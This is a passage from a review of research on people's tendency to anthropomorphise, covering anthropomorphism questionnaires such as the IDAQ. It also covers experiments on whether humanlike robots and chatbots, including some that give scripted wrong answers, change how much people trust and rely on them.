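The full questionnaire has another 15 items that don't count towards the score. They concern whether things are good-looking, active, useful, lethargic or durable, such as how lethargic the average camera is. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, describe these items as a control for people's readiness to attribute qualities of any kind. Someone who gives a 7 to both the wind's intentions and the camera's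 lethargy may simply tend to give high ratings.

### Reliability, stability and what the scores predict

People who give high ratings on one IDAQ item tend to give high ratings on the others. Researchers usually summarise this agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and by convention should be at least 0.7. Hortensius and colleagues found an alpha of 0.80 among 108 people, and *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports 0.87. The control items had an alpha of only 0.58 in Hortensius and colleagues' sample, unsurprisingly, since a thing's looks have little to do with how useful it is.

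According to the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* entry, the items form two groups, one for animals and one for everything else, so a high alpha doesn't prove that they measure a single tendency. The database catalogues questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, and its reviewers compare each one with a list of 13 good practices, of which the IDAQ meets 9. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley tested its reliability and validity, but they had fewer than ten respondents per item in the initial set, and they didn't describe how they decided on the number of groups or report how strongly each item belonged to its group. They started with 40 items, but the paper's appendix leaves out ten of them. These gaps don't make the scale a bad one, but they make it hard for anyone else to judge whether a different choice of items would have produced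 a different structure.

Dacey and Coane (2023), in *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, describe IDAQ scores as "reasonably stable over time". A trait measure needs this stability, because a score that changed from week to week would reflect mood more than a lasting tendency. Scores should still vary somewhat if the three-factor theory is right that temporary states also matter. Researchers who give the questionnaire only once can't separate the effects of those states from the lasting tendency.

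Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley found that the scores predict how much moral care people give an agent, how much responsibility and trust they place in it, and how much it influences them socially. Dacey and Coane note that, in that work, people with higher scores judged the destruction of machines or plants more harshly and reported greater trust in machines.

We would expect these links if the scale measures what it is meant to measure. But people who say they trust a machine may not rely on it, and testing whether they do requires machines that people can follow or override.

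### Rival questionnaires and shorter versions

In 2004, six years before the IDAQ, Chin, Sims and two colleagues presented a scale of how readily people anthropomorphise machines and animals. According to the HRI Scale Database entry *Anthropomorphic Tendencies Scale (ATS)* (2025), they gave no final list of items and no evidence that the scale was reliable or valid.

The main alternative to the IDAQ today is the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which has 20 statements about what people do and feel in everyday life, such as "On occasions I feel that my computer/printer is being deliberately awkward". Ten statements concern the present and ten concern childhood. Respondents rate how well each one fits them from 0 to 6, so the total runs from 0 to 120. Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism*, prefer it to the IDAQ, particularly for autistic respondents,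 because it covers concrete behaviour and beliefs, whereas the IDAQ requires people to think about abstractions such as free will.

When Clutterbuck and colleagues gave the Anthropomorphism Questionnaire to 492 British adults, the answers fitted poorly with the intended split between questions about the present and questions about childhood. This structure also failed a test of whether the questionnaire measures the same thing in people with many autistic traits as in people with few, which makes it hard to compare the two groups. The researchers removed the weakest items one by one until nine remained, and this version passed.

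Of the four remaining items about the present, three concern a computer or printer and one concerns the weather. The five about childhood all concern toys. The two sets of answers correlated at only about 0.3, so a person who saw toys as human in childhood may not see machines that way as an adult. Clutterbuck and colleagues advise future researchers to score the two sets separately, which leaves only the four present-day items for studying attitudes to machines.

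Researchers have also shortened the IDAQ. Weber, Roessler and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, used a nine-item version with a maximum score of 90, and its alpha fell to 0.73. Others have kept only the technology items. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* adapted a technology-only version to ask only about robots.

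The IDAQ-CF ("child form") is a version of the IDAQ for children. It breaks each question into two parts and gives one score for animals and another for technology and nature combined. *Kids See Human Too* reports a test in which 304 adults completed both versions, to check that the child form matches the original. The child form is better documented than the original. Reviewers at the HRI Scale Database (2025) credit it with enough respondents per item, a full list of initial items and figures for how strongly each item belongs to its group.

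### Who scores higher

The best-studied difference is between autistic and non-autistic people. Clutterbuck and colleagues set out to check a 2019 study by White and Remington, who had given the 20-item Anthropomorphism Questionnaire to 350 autistic and non-autistic adults. The autistic adults scored 0.27 standard deviations higher overall. The gap was 0.45 for current anthropomorphism and a negligible 0.09 for anthropomorphism in childhood.

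Autistic traits probably have a real but weak link with anthropomorphism. Clutterbuck and colleagues measured these traits in the general population instead of comparing people with and without a diagnosis. After they adjusted for age and sex, a rise of one standard deviation in autistic traits went with a rise of 0.14 in anthropomorphism on the long questionnaire and 0.11 on the nine-item version. Autistic traits accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation. When the researchers split people at the clinical cut-off, the link remained on the long questionnaire but was not reliable on the short one. Only 62 people were above the cut-off, so this analysis could easily have missed a small effect.

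White and Remington suggested that autistic people might anthropomorphise to cope with loneliness or to make their surroundings less uncertain, which are the two motives in the three-factor theory. Clutterbuck and colleagues offer another explanation, that autistic people may attribute mental states to both people and objects at least as often as anyone else does. They would then score high on anthropomorphism even if they sometimes misjudge what other people are thinking.

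That explanation holds only if readiness to see minds is separate from skill at reading them, and Hortensius and colleagues found some support for this. They pooled brain scans from 108 people who had watched *Partly Cloudy*, a short animated film. Scenes that prompt viewers to think about the characters' thoughts activate a particular network of brain regions. People's IDAQ scores were not consistently related to activity in that network.

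In a second experiment, 311 people rated a short film as they watched it. Those who saw more humanity in the characters while watching were better at understanding and predicting what the characters did, but IDAQ scores did not predict this. Neither measure was related to performance on a general test of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. A cartoon cloud with a face is designed to look as if it has a mind, so perhaps everyone saw one, regardless of their general tendency to anthropomorphise. People might have differed more in how they saw a machine with no humanlike features.

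Women often score higher than men, but the size of the gap depends on the questions. In the British sample, women averaged 37.1 on the long Anthropomorphism Questionnaire and men 29.5, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the gap came from the questions about childhood, on which women scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, compared with less than 0.2 on those about the present. Some of the difference may reflect which toys girls and boys had. *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, which used a five-item IDAQ with 82 people, found no significant difference between women and men in its English or German sample, although groups of that size would reveal only a large difference.

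Findings on age are mixed. Dacey and Coane cite one study in which older adults, especially older women, attributed more human qualities to robots than younger people did. They also cite a study in which older adults scored lower on a short IDAQ, and a meta-analysis of research on robots and chatbots in which anthropomorphism fell with age. In the survey about robot pets, people aged 18 to 24 found the robots much more alive, likeable and intelligent than people aged 35 to 44 did. But those are opinions of particular robots, and younger people may like new gadgets more for reasons unrelated to whether they see minds in them.

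Such comparisons can be fragile, as those between nationalities show. Weber and colleagues found that Germans averaged 38.4 on the nine-item IDAQ, Canadians 34.3 and Danes 33.3. The gap between Germans and Danes is nearly half a standard deviation. But the Germans answered in German, while the Danes and Canadians answered in English, so the translation could have produced the difference. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, the English sample scored higher than the German sample on the five-item version (11.6 against 9.4), but the difference was not statistically reliable. Neither result is good evidence that Germans are unusually ready or reluctant to see minds in things.

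Results on personality and relationships are also mixed. An online survey of 509 people, *Individual difference factors related to anthropomorphic tendency*, links the tendency to personality, relationship status, a personal connection to animals and a reliance on intuition. Macdonald and colleagues found that the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) had no effect on how people saw robots. Their test was crude, because they measured all five traits with only ten questions and split people into high and low halves on each trait.

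They also asked pet owners how attached they were to their animals. Owners who avoided closeness with their pets saw the robots much as others did. Anxiety about a pet's wellbeing or absence was related to how people saw some of the robots. The direction is unclear because the article describes higher ratings from anxious owners but reports negative coefficients.

Children who pretend more seem readier to see minds in things. *Imagining Others' Minds* reports a positive relation between role play and scores on the child form among 90 children aged five, seven and nine. The paper proposes that pretending to be someone else and crediting a toy or a machine with feelings both draw on the same ability to imagine a mind. Another possible explanation is that some children answer yes to fanciful questions more readily.

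### How much the trait explains

For human-AI teams, how well a score predicts the way someone will see a particular machine matters more than who scores high. The survey about robot pets gives some of the clearest evidence on this. Participants watched one-minute videos of five robots: Paro, which looks like a baby seal; Petit Qoobo, a furry cushion with a tail; Cozmo, a small toy robot; NAO, a humanoid; and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. They rated how alive, likeable and intelligent each one seemed, and how open they were to having it as a household pet.

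IDAQ scores accounted for 6.2 per cent of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and 4.3 per cent of the variation in how open people were to them as pets (a correlation of 0.21). The scores were related to likeability mainly for the two animal-like robots, Paro and Petit Qoobo. The researchers estimated that two people 44 points apart on the IDAQ (two standard deviations in this sample) would differ by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale in how much they liked either robot.

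The percentages describe variation across 815 ratings from 163 people, and some of that variation is between robots. For example, nearly everyone found the Roomba less alive than the others, which a person's general readiness to see minds can't explain. The trait could therefore account for more than 6 per cent of the differences between people. The correlations also look more certain than they are, because they treat each rating as though it came from a separate person.

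Even on a generous reading, most of the disagreement remains unexplained. A short measure of discomfort with emotional interaction with robots did about as well as the IDAQ, accounting for 4.8 per cent of the variation in openness. Forty-six per cent of participants rejected robot pets because they are artificial, an objection someone can hold even if a robot seems quite lively to them.

Questions about AI itself may predict more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) recorded 29 characteristics of each participant on the first day and then measured how human a companion chatbot seemed over three weeks. A model with six of those characteristics explained 35 per cent of the variation. Of the characteristics unrelated to AI, only the wish to connect socially held up in both models the researchers tried. They chose the predictors after seeing the data, so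 a new sample would probably give a lower figure. Still, 35 per cent is well above what the IDAQ achieved with robots, and the result fits a common pattern in psychology, where attitudes to a specific thing predict reactions to it better than broad traits do.

### Stated belief and spontaneous perception

An IDAQ score reflects what people are willing to say after brief thought. Dacey and Coane object that anthropomorphism also has automatic components, which such questions cannot measure. They cite the finding that people treat computers socially while denying that computers have human qualities. If the automatic components drive behaviour, two people with the same low score might react very differently to a chatbot's apology.

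Weber and colleagues tested whether the IDAQ predicts spontaneous reactions, using houses instead of machines. They showed 305 people photographs of 50 house fronts and asked them to complete the sentences "This house is…" and "This house makes me…" for each. They then used a language program to score how often each adjective appears in contexts similar to those of words such as "friend" and "neighbour". People with high IDAQ scores did not use more human adjectives than others.

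But IDAQ scores did predict people's ratings when the researchers asked them directly how much each house had a face or looked childlike, friendly or threatening. The effect was modest and only just statistically significant. The researchers estimated that a ten-year difference in age affected these ratings as much as a 27-point difference in IDAQ score.

The adjectives are a doubtful measure of perception, so they are weak evidence that the questionnaire captures opinions and misses perception. Someone who writes "This house makes me happy" is describing herself. The researchers also translated many of the German and Danish answers into English by machine. The adjective scores were unrelated to the direct ratings of the same houses, so the adjectives may not have measured anthropomorphism at all.

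Other indirect measures have had similar trouble. Researchers have recorded sweat, heart rhythm, pupils and gaze while people interacted with robots. In one experiment that Dacey and Coane describe, people played a game with a robot called Robovie and later sorted silhouettes into humans and objects. They recognised human shapes more easily after seeing a picture of Robovie, which suggests that they had come to associate it with humans. But the researchers could not change this effect independently of what people said about Robovie, so they failed to show that the two come from separate processes. They also had no established indirect measure to compare theirs with. Dacey and Coane conclude that the results so far "do not tell a coherent story".

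One alternative to questionnaires relies on misread faces. A monkey that bares its teeth is usually afraid or submissive, but to people it seems to be smiling. Participants saw animals that looked happy or sad, then sorted words as positive or negative. They made more mistakes when the word clashed with the animal's apparent mood, and the effect seemed more robust in older adults. No IDAQ item could reveal this error, because people are wrong about which emotion the animal has, not whether it has any. The method has so far been used with animals, and it is not known whether it would work with a robot's face.

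Questionnaires can still be reasonably defended, because IDAQ scores are fairly stable and predict some of the judgements they should. Nobody has yet shown this for the indirect measures. Dacey and Coane themselves want to supplement questionnaires, not replace them. People's explicit beliefs may also matter more in some settings than in others. An analyst with an hour to decide whether to accept an AI's report can act on considered beliefs, but someone who snaps at a voice assistant probably doesn't consult them.

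### Animals, machines and chatbots in one score

Ana scored 38, with 27 points from animals and 6 from technology. Suppose another respondent, Ben, also scores 38, but with 12 points from animals, 4 from nature and 22 from technology. He sees far more mind in machines than Ana does, but a researcher who used only the totals would expect them to react to a robot in the same way.

The animal items are also hard to interpret. Animals do have minds, as Dacey and Coane point out, and the question is what sort. Ana's 8 for a cheetah's emotions may reflect some knowledge of biology. Answers about animals and answers about machines may also depend on different circumstances. Neuroscience News' *The Social Roots of Treating Animals Like People* describes research in which city living, education, religion and social integration affected how readily people gave animals human characteristics. Weber and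 colleagues mention the idea that city dwellers anthropomorphise animals more because they know them less well, and that country people may do the same with computers. If so, adding the two sets of answers together could cancel out a difference that each would show alone.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the questions about animals. The original analysis supports this, because answers about animals formed one group and answers about technology and nature formed another. Someone who thinks the ocean has some consciousness is more likely than others to think a robot does too.

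Dropping the nature items too, and keeping only the five about technology, is harder to justify. Someone who says that the average robot is conscious will naturally rate a particular robot as more humanlike, because the two questions are nearly the same. A technology-only score may predict better for this reason alone, in which case it would measure an opinion about machines more than a general trait. The broad score is a weaker predictor, but when it does predict reactions to a machine, the result is more informative, because a person's view of mountains and trees has no obvious bearing on robots.

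Another problem is that the technology items date from 2010. They mention cars, televisions, computers and robots, but no machine that holds a conversation. Someone who said then that a computer had a mind of its own was probably thinking of crashes and lost files, while someone who gives the same answer now may be thinking of a chatbot that gives advice. The same score could therefore reflect different beliefs, and news about AI could raise scores without making anyone readier to anthropomorphise.

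Researchers have begun to adapt the questions. For *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, they reworded the items so that participants rated only chatbots, on qualities such as intentions, consciousness and desires. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) used the 15 original items and added three about chatbots and three about humans, but the respondents were language models, so the results can't show how the new items work with people.

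Evidence on whether the older trait measures still predict reactions to chatbots is mixed. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Folk and colleagues in which people's tendency to anthropomorphise predicted how socially connected they felt after talking to a chatbot. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), IDAQ scores correlated weakly or not at all with how people saw language models that wrote in Standard American English or African American English. The researchers, who had expected a positive link, suggest that the task, the quality of the answers and the familiarity of the language mattered more than a stable trait. However, outdated questionnaire items would also produce weak correlations.

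One argument for keeping the IDAQ is that ten of its 15 items, such as the one about whether the wind has intentions, have nothing to do with technology, so chatbots have not changed what they mean. For the other five, researchers could repeat Clutterbuck and colleagues' check on autistic traits, this time comparing people who use chatbots every day with people who never do. If the answers were related to each other differently in the two groups, the groups' scores would not be comparable.

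## Experiments that make a machine seem more human and measure trust

People who see minds in machines also tend to say they trust them, and experimenters have tested whether a more humanlike design raises trust. In the best-known of these experiments, *The mind in the machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, others rode in a car that steered and controlled its own speed, and the rest rode in the same self-driving car but with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice.

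People trusted a self-driving car named Iris more than one without a name. When the researchers staged a crash that was another driver's fault, Iris's passengers reacted more calmly and blamed the car less than the nameless car's passengers did.

The two cars drove the same way, so the two groups can't both have trusted their car the right amount. But the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The voice corrected undertrust if the passengers in the nameless car were needlessly nervous, but produced overtrust if their trust was about right. Many later experiments have the same gap because they measured trust without comparing it with the machine's accuracy.

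### Humanlike robots

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that humanlike design helps on average, but not for every outcome or kind of robot. In *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (2021), Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants in total. They found a medium-sized benefit (by convention, around half a standard deviation). But that average combines very different outcomes, and most of the studies measured people's impressions of the robot. Humanlike design did not reliably make robots seem safer or improve people's performance on tasks with them. It helped consistently only with robots meant for social contact.

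Another meta-analysis, covering 65 articles on trust in AI, found that anthropomorphism and the system's performance were among the factors associated with trust, according to *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026). These associations are not necessarily causal.

In industrial work the effect can reverse. Roesler, Onnasch and Majer (2020) had people work with a robot that had either a humanlike or a technical design. Unexpectedly, participants judged the humanlike version less reliable. But they did not see that version as more human, so the result may have little to do with anthropomorphism. Perhaps people expect a factory machine to be precise and doubt it when it has decoration that serves no purpose in the work.

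### Humanlike chatbots

Chatbots allow a better-controlled test than robots, because a researcher can change a chatbot's manner with a few lines of instructions without changing the underlying model. The largest experiment of this kind is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, by a team at Google. In a first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about everyday topics such as food. Sixty-eight per cent called it at least somewhat humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or not, about a third of participants mentioned how the conversation flowed and more than a fifth mentioned the speed of the replies, but fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul.

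The team used these answers to design the main experiment, with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some participants talked to a chatbot with a human name and picture, an informal tone and replies that varied in speed and length. Others talked to one that was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third group's chatbot had both sets of features, and a fourth group's had neither. On a five-point scale, participants rated the chatbot with both sets 0.39 points more human than the one with neither.

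To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. Each point sent tripled in value, and the chatbot then decided how many to give back. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. However, people sent more messages to the most humanlike version, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

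A game like this mainly tests relationship trust, because the player has to guess whether the chatbot will share, and its knowledge of the world hardly matters. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which may have hidden any effect of a friendly manner. However, participants' ratings of how far they trusted the chatbot and its information did not rise overall either. These results don't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot too much, because the researchers compared one design with another, and a chat about food offers few errors to catch.

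The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a humanlike presentation but no extra warmth. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, with good reason. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. The team also compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five of these would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The chatbot with both sets of features also did not seem reliably more human to Japanese participants, so they may simply have disliked the emojis and casual tone.

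In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied financial advice, a more serious subject than food. They had 1,256 people, nearly all American, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and wrote in a friendly or mechanical style. The researchers tested all eight combinations.

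Of the three features, writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, but it was only under a fifth of a standard deviation. The photograph had a smaller effect, and the name had none. None of the features, alone or combined, reliably changed trust. Yet people who saw the adviser as more human did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its warmth and good will.

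Reani and colleagues infer that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. But they did not assign people to see it as human, so the correlations between seeming human and being trusted have the same weakness as those from a questionnaire. People who liked the advice may have rated the adviser highly on everything. The lack of a direct effect of design on trust isn't strong evidence against their view either. On a seven-point scale, people rated the fully humanlike adviser only 0.57 points more humanlike than the fully mechanical one. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that rise would increase trust in the adviser's good will by only about 0.24 points, which the researchers could easily have missed with some 157 people per version.

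The link between seeing the adviser as human and trusting it was weaker among people who said they knew a lot about investing. Those in this group who saw the adviser as more human also tended to think its recommendation was riskier, perhaps because they thought a chatty style was out of place in a discussion of money. Nobody assessed the quality of the investments, so we can't tell whether the experts or the novices judged the risk better.

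### Warmth, competence and kinds of trust

"More human" can mean friendlier, cleverer or more sympathetic, and these qualities need not affect trust equally. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied them separately. Their 115 participants, aged 21 on average, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot. For about half the participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, they did the same with two kinds of empathy: cognitive (working out what someone feels) and affective (seeming to share the feeling). The table shows how average ratings on seven-point scales changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

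| Quality | Change in humanlikeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No reliable change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No reliable change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human but did not affect trust. The chatbot also seemed more human when people talked to it about relationships or a healthy lifestyle than about history or biology, but they did not trust it more. Seeing a machine as human and trusting it are therefore easier to separate than the story of Iris suggests.

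Warmth raised trust somewhat in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, which seems to conflict with the Google team's result. The explanation may be that added warmth increases trust only when the machine starts out cold. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the benefit came from moving from minimal to medium warmth, and more warmth added almost nothing. In the Google experiment, even the plainest chatbot was a version of GPT-4o, which is sociable by default.

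Friendlier chatbots also seemed slightly more competent to participants, so part of the effect of warmth on trust may be due to apparent competence. Competence had no reliable effect on humanlikeness, either alone or in combination with warmth, so the ratings don't support Kadambi and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots seemed most human when they were both capable and kind. Trust followed competence, which is encouraging, but a chatbot can sound competent and be wrong, and the researchers did not compare trust with the accuracy of the answers.

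Mao and colleagues tested whether signs of ability make an assistant seem more human. They added an AI assistant to a Reddit page about COVID-19 vaccines and showed the page to 270 American Reddit users. Some saw an assistant that only summarised the post, while others saw one that also labelled the post's topic and checked its facts. Half of each group also saw a short explanation of the assistant's output.

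People found the assistant with three functions more versatile, especially if they scored well on a test of AI knowledge. After the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran, neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably changed how human or trustworthy the assistant seemed. No version of the assistant had humanlike features, and people rated its humanlikeness at only 2.6 out of 7 on average, so we can infer little from the experiment about the effect of giving it a face or a personality.

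Its more useful result is that, among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human were more likely to think it had their interests at heart (standardised coefficient 0.34). They were not reliably more likely to think it honest (0.07) or able (0.02). This fits the distinction between relationship trust and performance trust. But all these ratings came from the same survey, so we can't tell from them what caused what. The researchers had also checked the assistant's output for accuracy beforehand, so participants had no errors to accept or reject.

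### A conversational chatbot that gives false information

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* describes an experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a list and received false information in reply, so extra trust in it was clearly a mistake. The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and less so with others.

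People trusted the conversational assistant more, even though it was wrong. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). Liao and Sundar attribute the higher trust to the negative machine heuristic, their term for the rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. People are less likely to apply this rule when an assistant talks like a person, so they lose one reason to doubt what it tells them.

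This is better evidence of overtrust than the experiment with Iris, because we know the additional trust was undeserved. But nobody in this experiment received true information, so it can show that a conversational style makes people more willing to believe errors, but not whether it makes them worse at telling errors from correct answers. The style might also make people believe true answers more readily, which would help them whenever the assistant was right.

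Liao and Sundar also tested whether a chance to verify the information would restore some doubt. One group had no such chance, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to press a verification button before continuing. A fourth could choose whether to press one, and nearly half did. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that those who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims.

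People who chose to press the button may already have been more doubtful, and comparing them with people who didn't would then make the tool look better than it is. The compulsory button is a fairer test because chance decided who had to use it. It is also more practical, since more than half of people skip an optional check. But a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as good in this experiment as one that helped them find errors. Before adding the button to a real health assistant, a designer would need to know how it affects belief in correct medical advice.

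### AI teammates with different error rates

A stricter test varies both the machine's manner and how often it is right. Bailey (2025) did this in the first experiment of *Human or machine?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow. Each of the 44 participants led a small team that had 90 seconds to name the continent, country and city shown in a screenshot. A human teammate and an AI teammate each suggested an answer, usually a different one, and the participant made the final decision. Bailey had written both teammates' answers in advance. Participants saw the correct location after each of the 30 rounds, so they could learn which teammate to believe.

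For half the participants, the AI was called Pixie and was warm and enthusiastic about joining the team, while for the others it was terse and technical. The AI was right 90 per cent of the time in the reliable version and 60 per cent in the unreliable one, although the thesis also gives these figures as 60 and 30 per cent. The human teammate was right 30 per cent of the time.

Bailey reports that humanlike design can increase trust, depending on the AI's reliability, and warns that people may overtrust an unreliable AI with a humanlike manner. The experiment's design makes overtrust hard to establish, because participants showed their trust by marking, on a line from "Human" to "AI", which teammate had influenced them more. If the unreliable AI was right 60 per cent of the time, it was still twice as accurate as the human, so it was sensible to rely on it much more than on the human, whatever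 its manner.

Pixie was warmer than the terse AI, but it also gave reasons for its answers. Bailey modelled these answers on the human teammate's, which drew on clues such as architecture, road signs and languages, whereas the terse AI gave only a location. People may have trusted Pixie more because it gave reasons. Each of the four groups also had only 11 people, so a few unusually trusting participants could have changed the result.

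Two further experiments in the thesis tested other social features. In one, an AI teammate that used emojis could increase trust and a sense of connection, but this again varied with its reliability. In the other, the AI either adapted its behaviour to people's social expectations or failed to match them. Adapting well could help trust, but a poor match led to mistrust and worse performance, and Bailey found that the poor match had the stronger effects. This is a reason to be cautious about giving machines social skills they can't use well. Researchers have separately studied how people react when a humanlike machine makes a mistake, in experiments on trust repair.

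### Chatbots described as companions

Researchers can also change what people hear about a machine without changing the machine itself. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three short videos about large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. One presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions. In the first experiment, 470 American adults watched one of the videos or no video, then rated how much they thought these models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

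People who had watched the companion video saw more of a mind in the models, giving an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They credited the models with more thought and emotion, though not with bodily states such as tiredness. But they did not trust the models more. Their trust in what the models write averaged 4.31 out of 7, lower than the 4.77 among people who had watched the tool video, which stressed usefulness.

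The second experiment measured how much 604 people relied on an AI's replies when they were right and when they were wrong. Participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers made half of the replies wrong and, independently, made half contradict themselves. For example, one reply stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

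The companion video again made people see more of a mind in language models, but it did not make them rely more on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75 per cent after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video and 76 per cent after no video. Every group relied on Theta far too much. Participants accepted about 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 71 per cent of its right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer from general knowledge, so participants had little way to judge Theta's answers except by how plausible it sounded.

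People were more suspicious of contradictory replies, accepting 62 per cent of them compared with 85 per cent of the consistent ones. The drop was steepest among people who had watched the machine video, from 87 to 57 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of an AI as a machine helps people stay alert. That would be useful in ordinary life, where a contradiction is often a sign of error. In this experiment, however, the contradictory replies were right as often as the consistent ones, so rejecting them would not in itself have improved anyone's score.

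### Warm and neutral chatbots with right and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied a chatbot's manner and recorded whether people followed its errors. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. One version of the chatbot was neutral. The other began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The researchers made the warm answers by rewriting the neutral ones, so both versions gave the same information.

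An attentive person could catch at least some of the errors. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered with the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a group of animals.

When the chatbot was wrong, a person's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but warmth also raised the odds of agreement by a factor of about 1.9 when the chatbot was right, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The two estimates are so close that warmth probably made people more likely to agree in general, without necessarily making them worse at telling good answers from bad. In the invented example of Persons A and B, warmth would push someone towards A, who goes along with the machine whether or not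 it is right.

Warmth did not reliably reduce the number of correct answers, even on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. But this measure could miss a harmful effect, because each question had four options, and people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the two other wrong ones. The finding about agreement also needs to be replicated, since it is one modest result from many tests.

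Participants could check the chatbot's answers using a web search button on each page, or by going to other chatbots and websites. A browser extension recorded these visits. Consulting other AI tools was associated with slightly higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary websites was not. Liao and Sundar found that verification helps, but they measured a different outcome, whether people came to doubt a false claim. Yazan and colleagues measured whether people found the right answer, which is often harder than doubting a wrong one, and they chose questions on which online sources conflict.

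Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the chatbot. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer had a reliable effect on whether people checked. People who said they trusted chatbots in general were less likely to check. They did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

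## Studies of which people trust machines too much or too little

Yazan and colleagues found differences between people as a side result, but other researchers study them directly. These researchers give everyone much the same machine, measure people's traits or beliefs, and see who trusts it most. Few of their studies can show whether that trust is too high.

### Traits that might distort trust

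Besides dispositional anthropomorphism, studies repeatedly examine three traits. The first is a general readiness to trust machines. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) attributes this trait to culture and personality, and distinguishes it from trust that depends on the situation or on experience with a particular system. A common questionnaire measures it with six statements, such as "Technology is reliable". The second trait is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that automation hardly ever fails. It can include an all-or-none belief that a system either works perfectly or is useless. The third is dislike or fear of robots. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale measures this with 14 items on discomfort with interacting with robots, their influence on society and emotional exchanges with them.

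People who trust readily are likely to rely too much on a machine that performs poorly. Those who expect perfection are likely to trust a new machine too much, then too little after it makes a mistake or two. Those who dislike robots are likely to reject good advice from them, and Matthews and colleagues expect them to be especially distrustful of a robot that simulates human behaviour and emotions. The effect of anthropomorphism is harder to predict because, according to Matthews and colleagues, someone who sees an AI as a teammate may accept what it says uncritically but may also believe that it wants to dominate the team.

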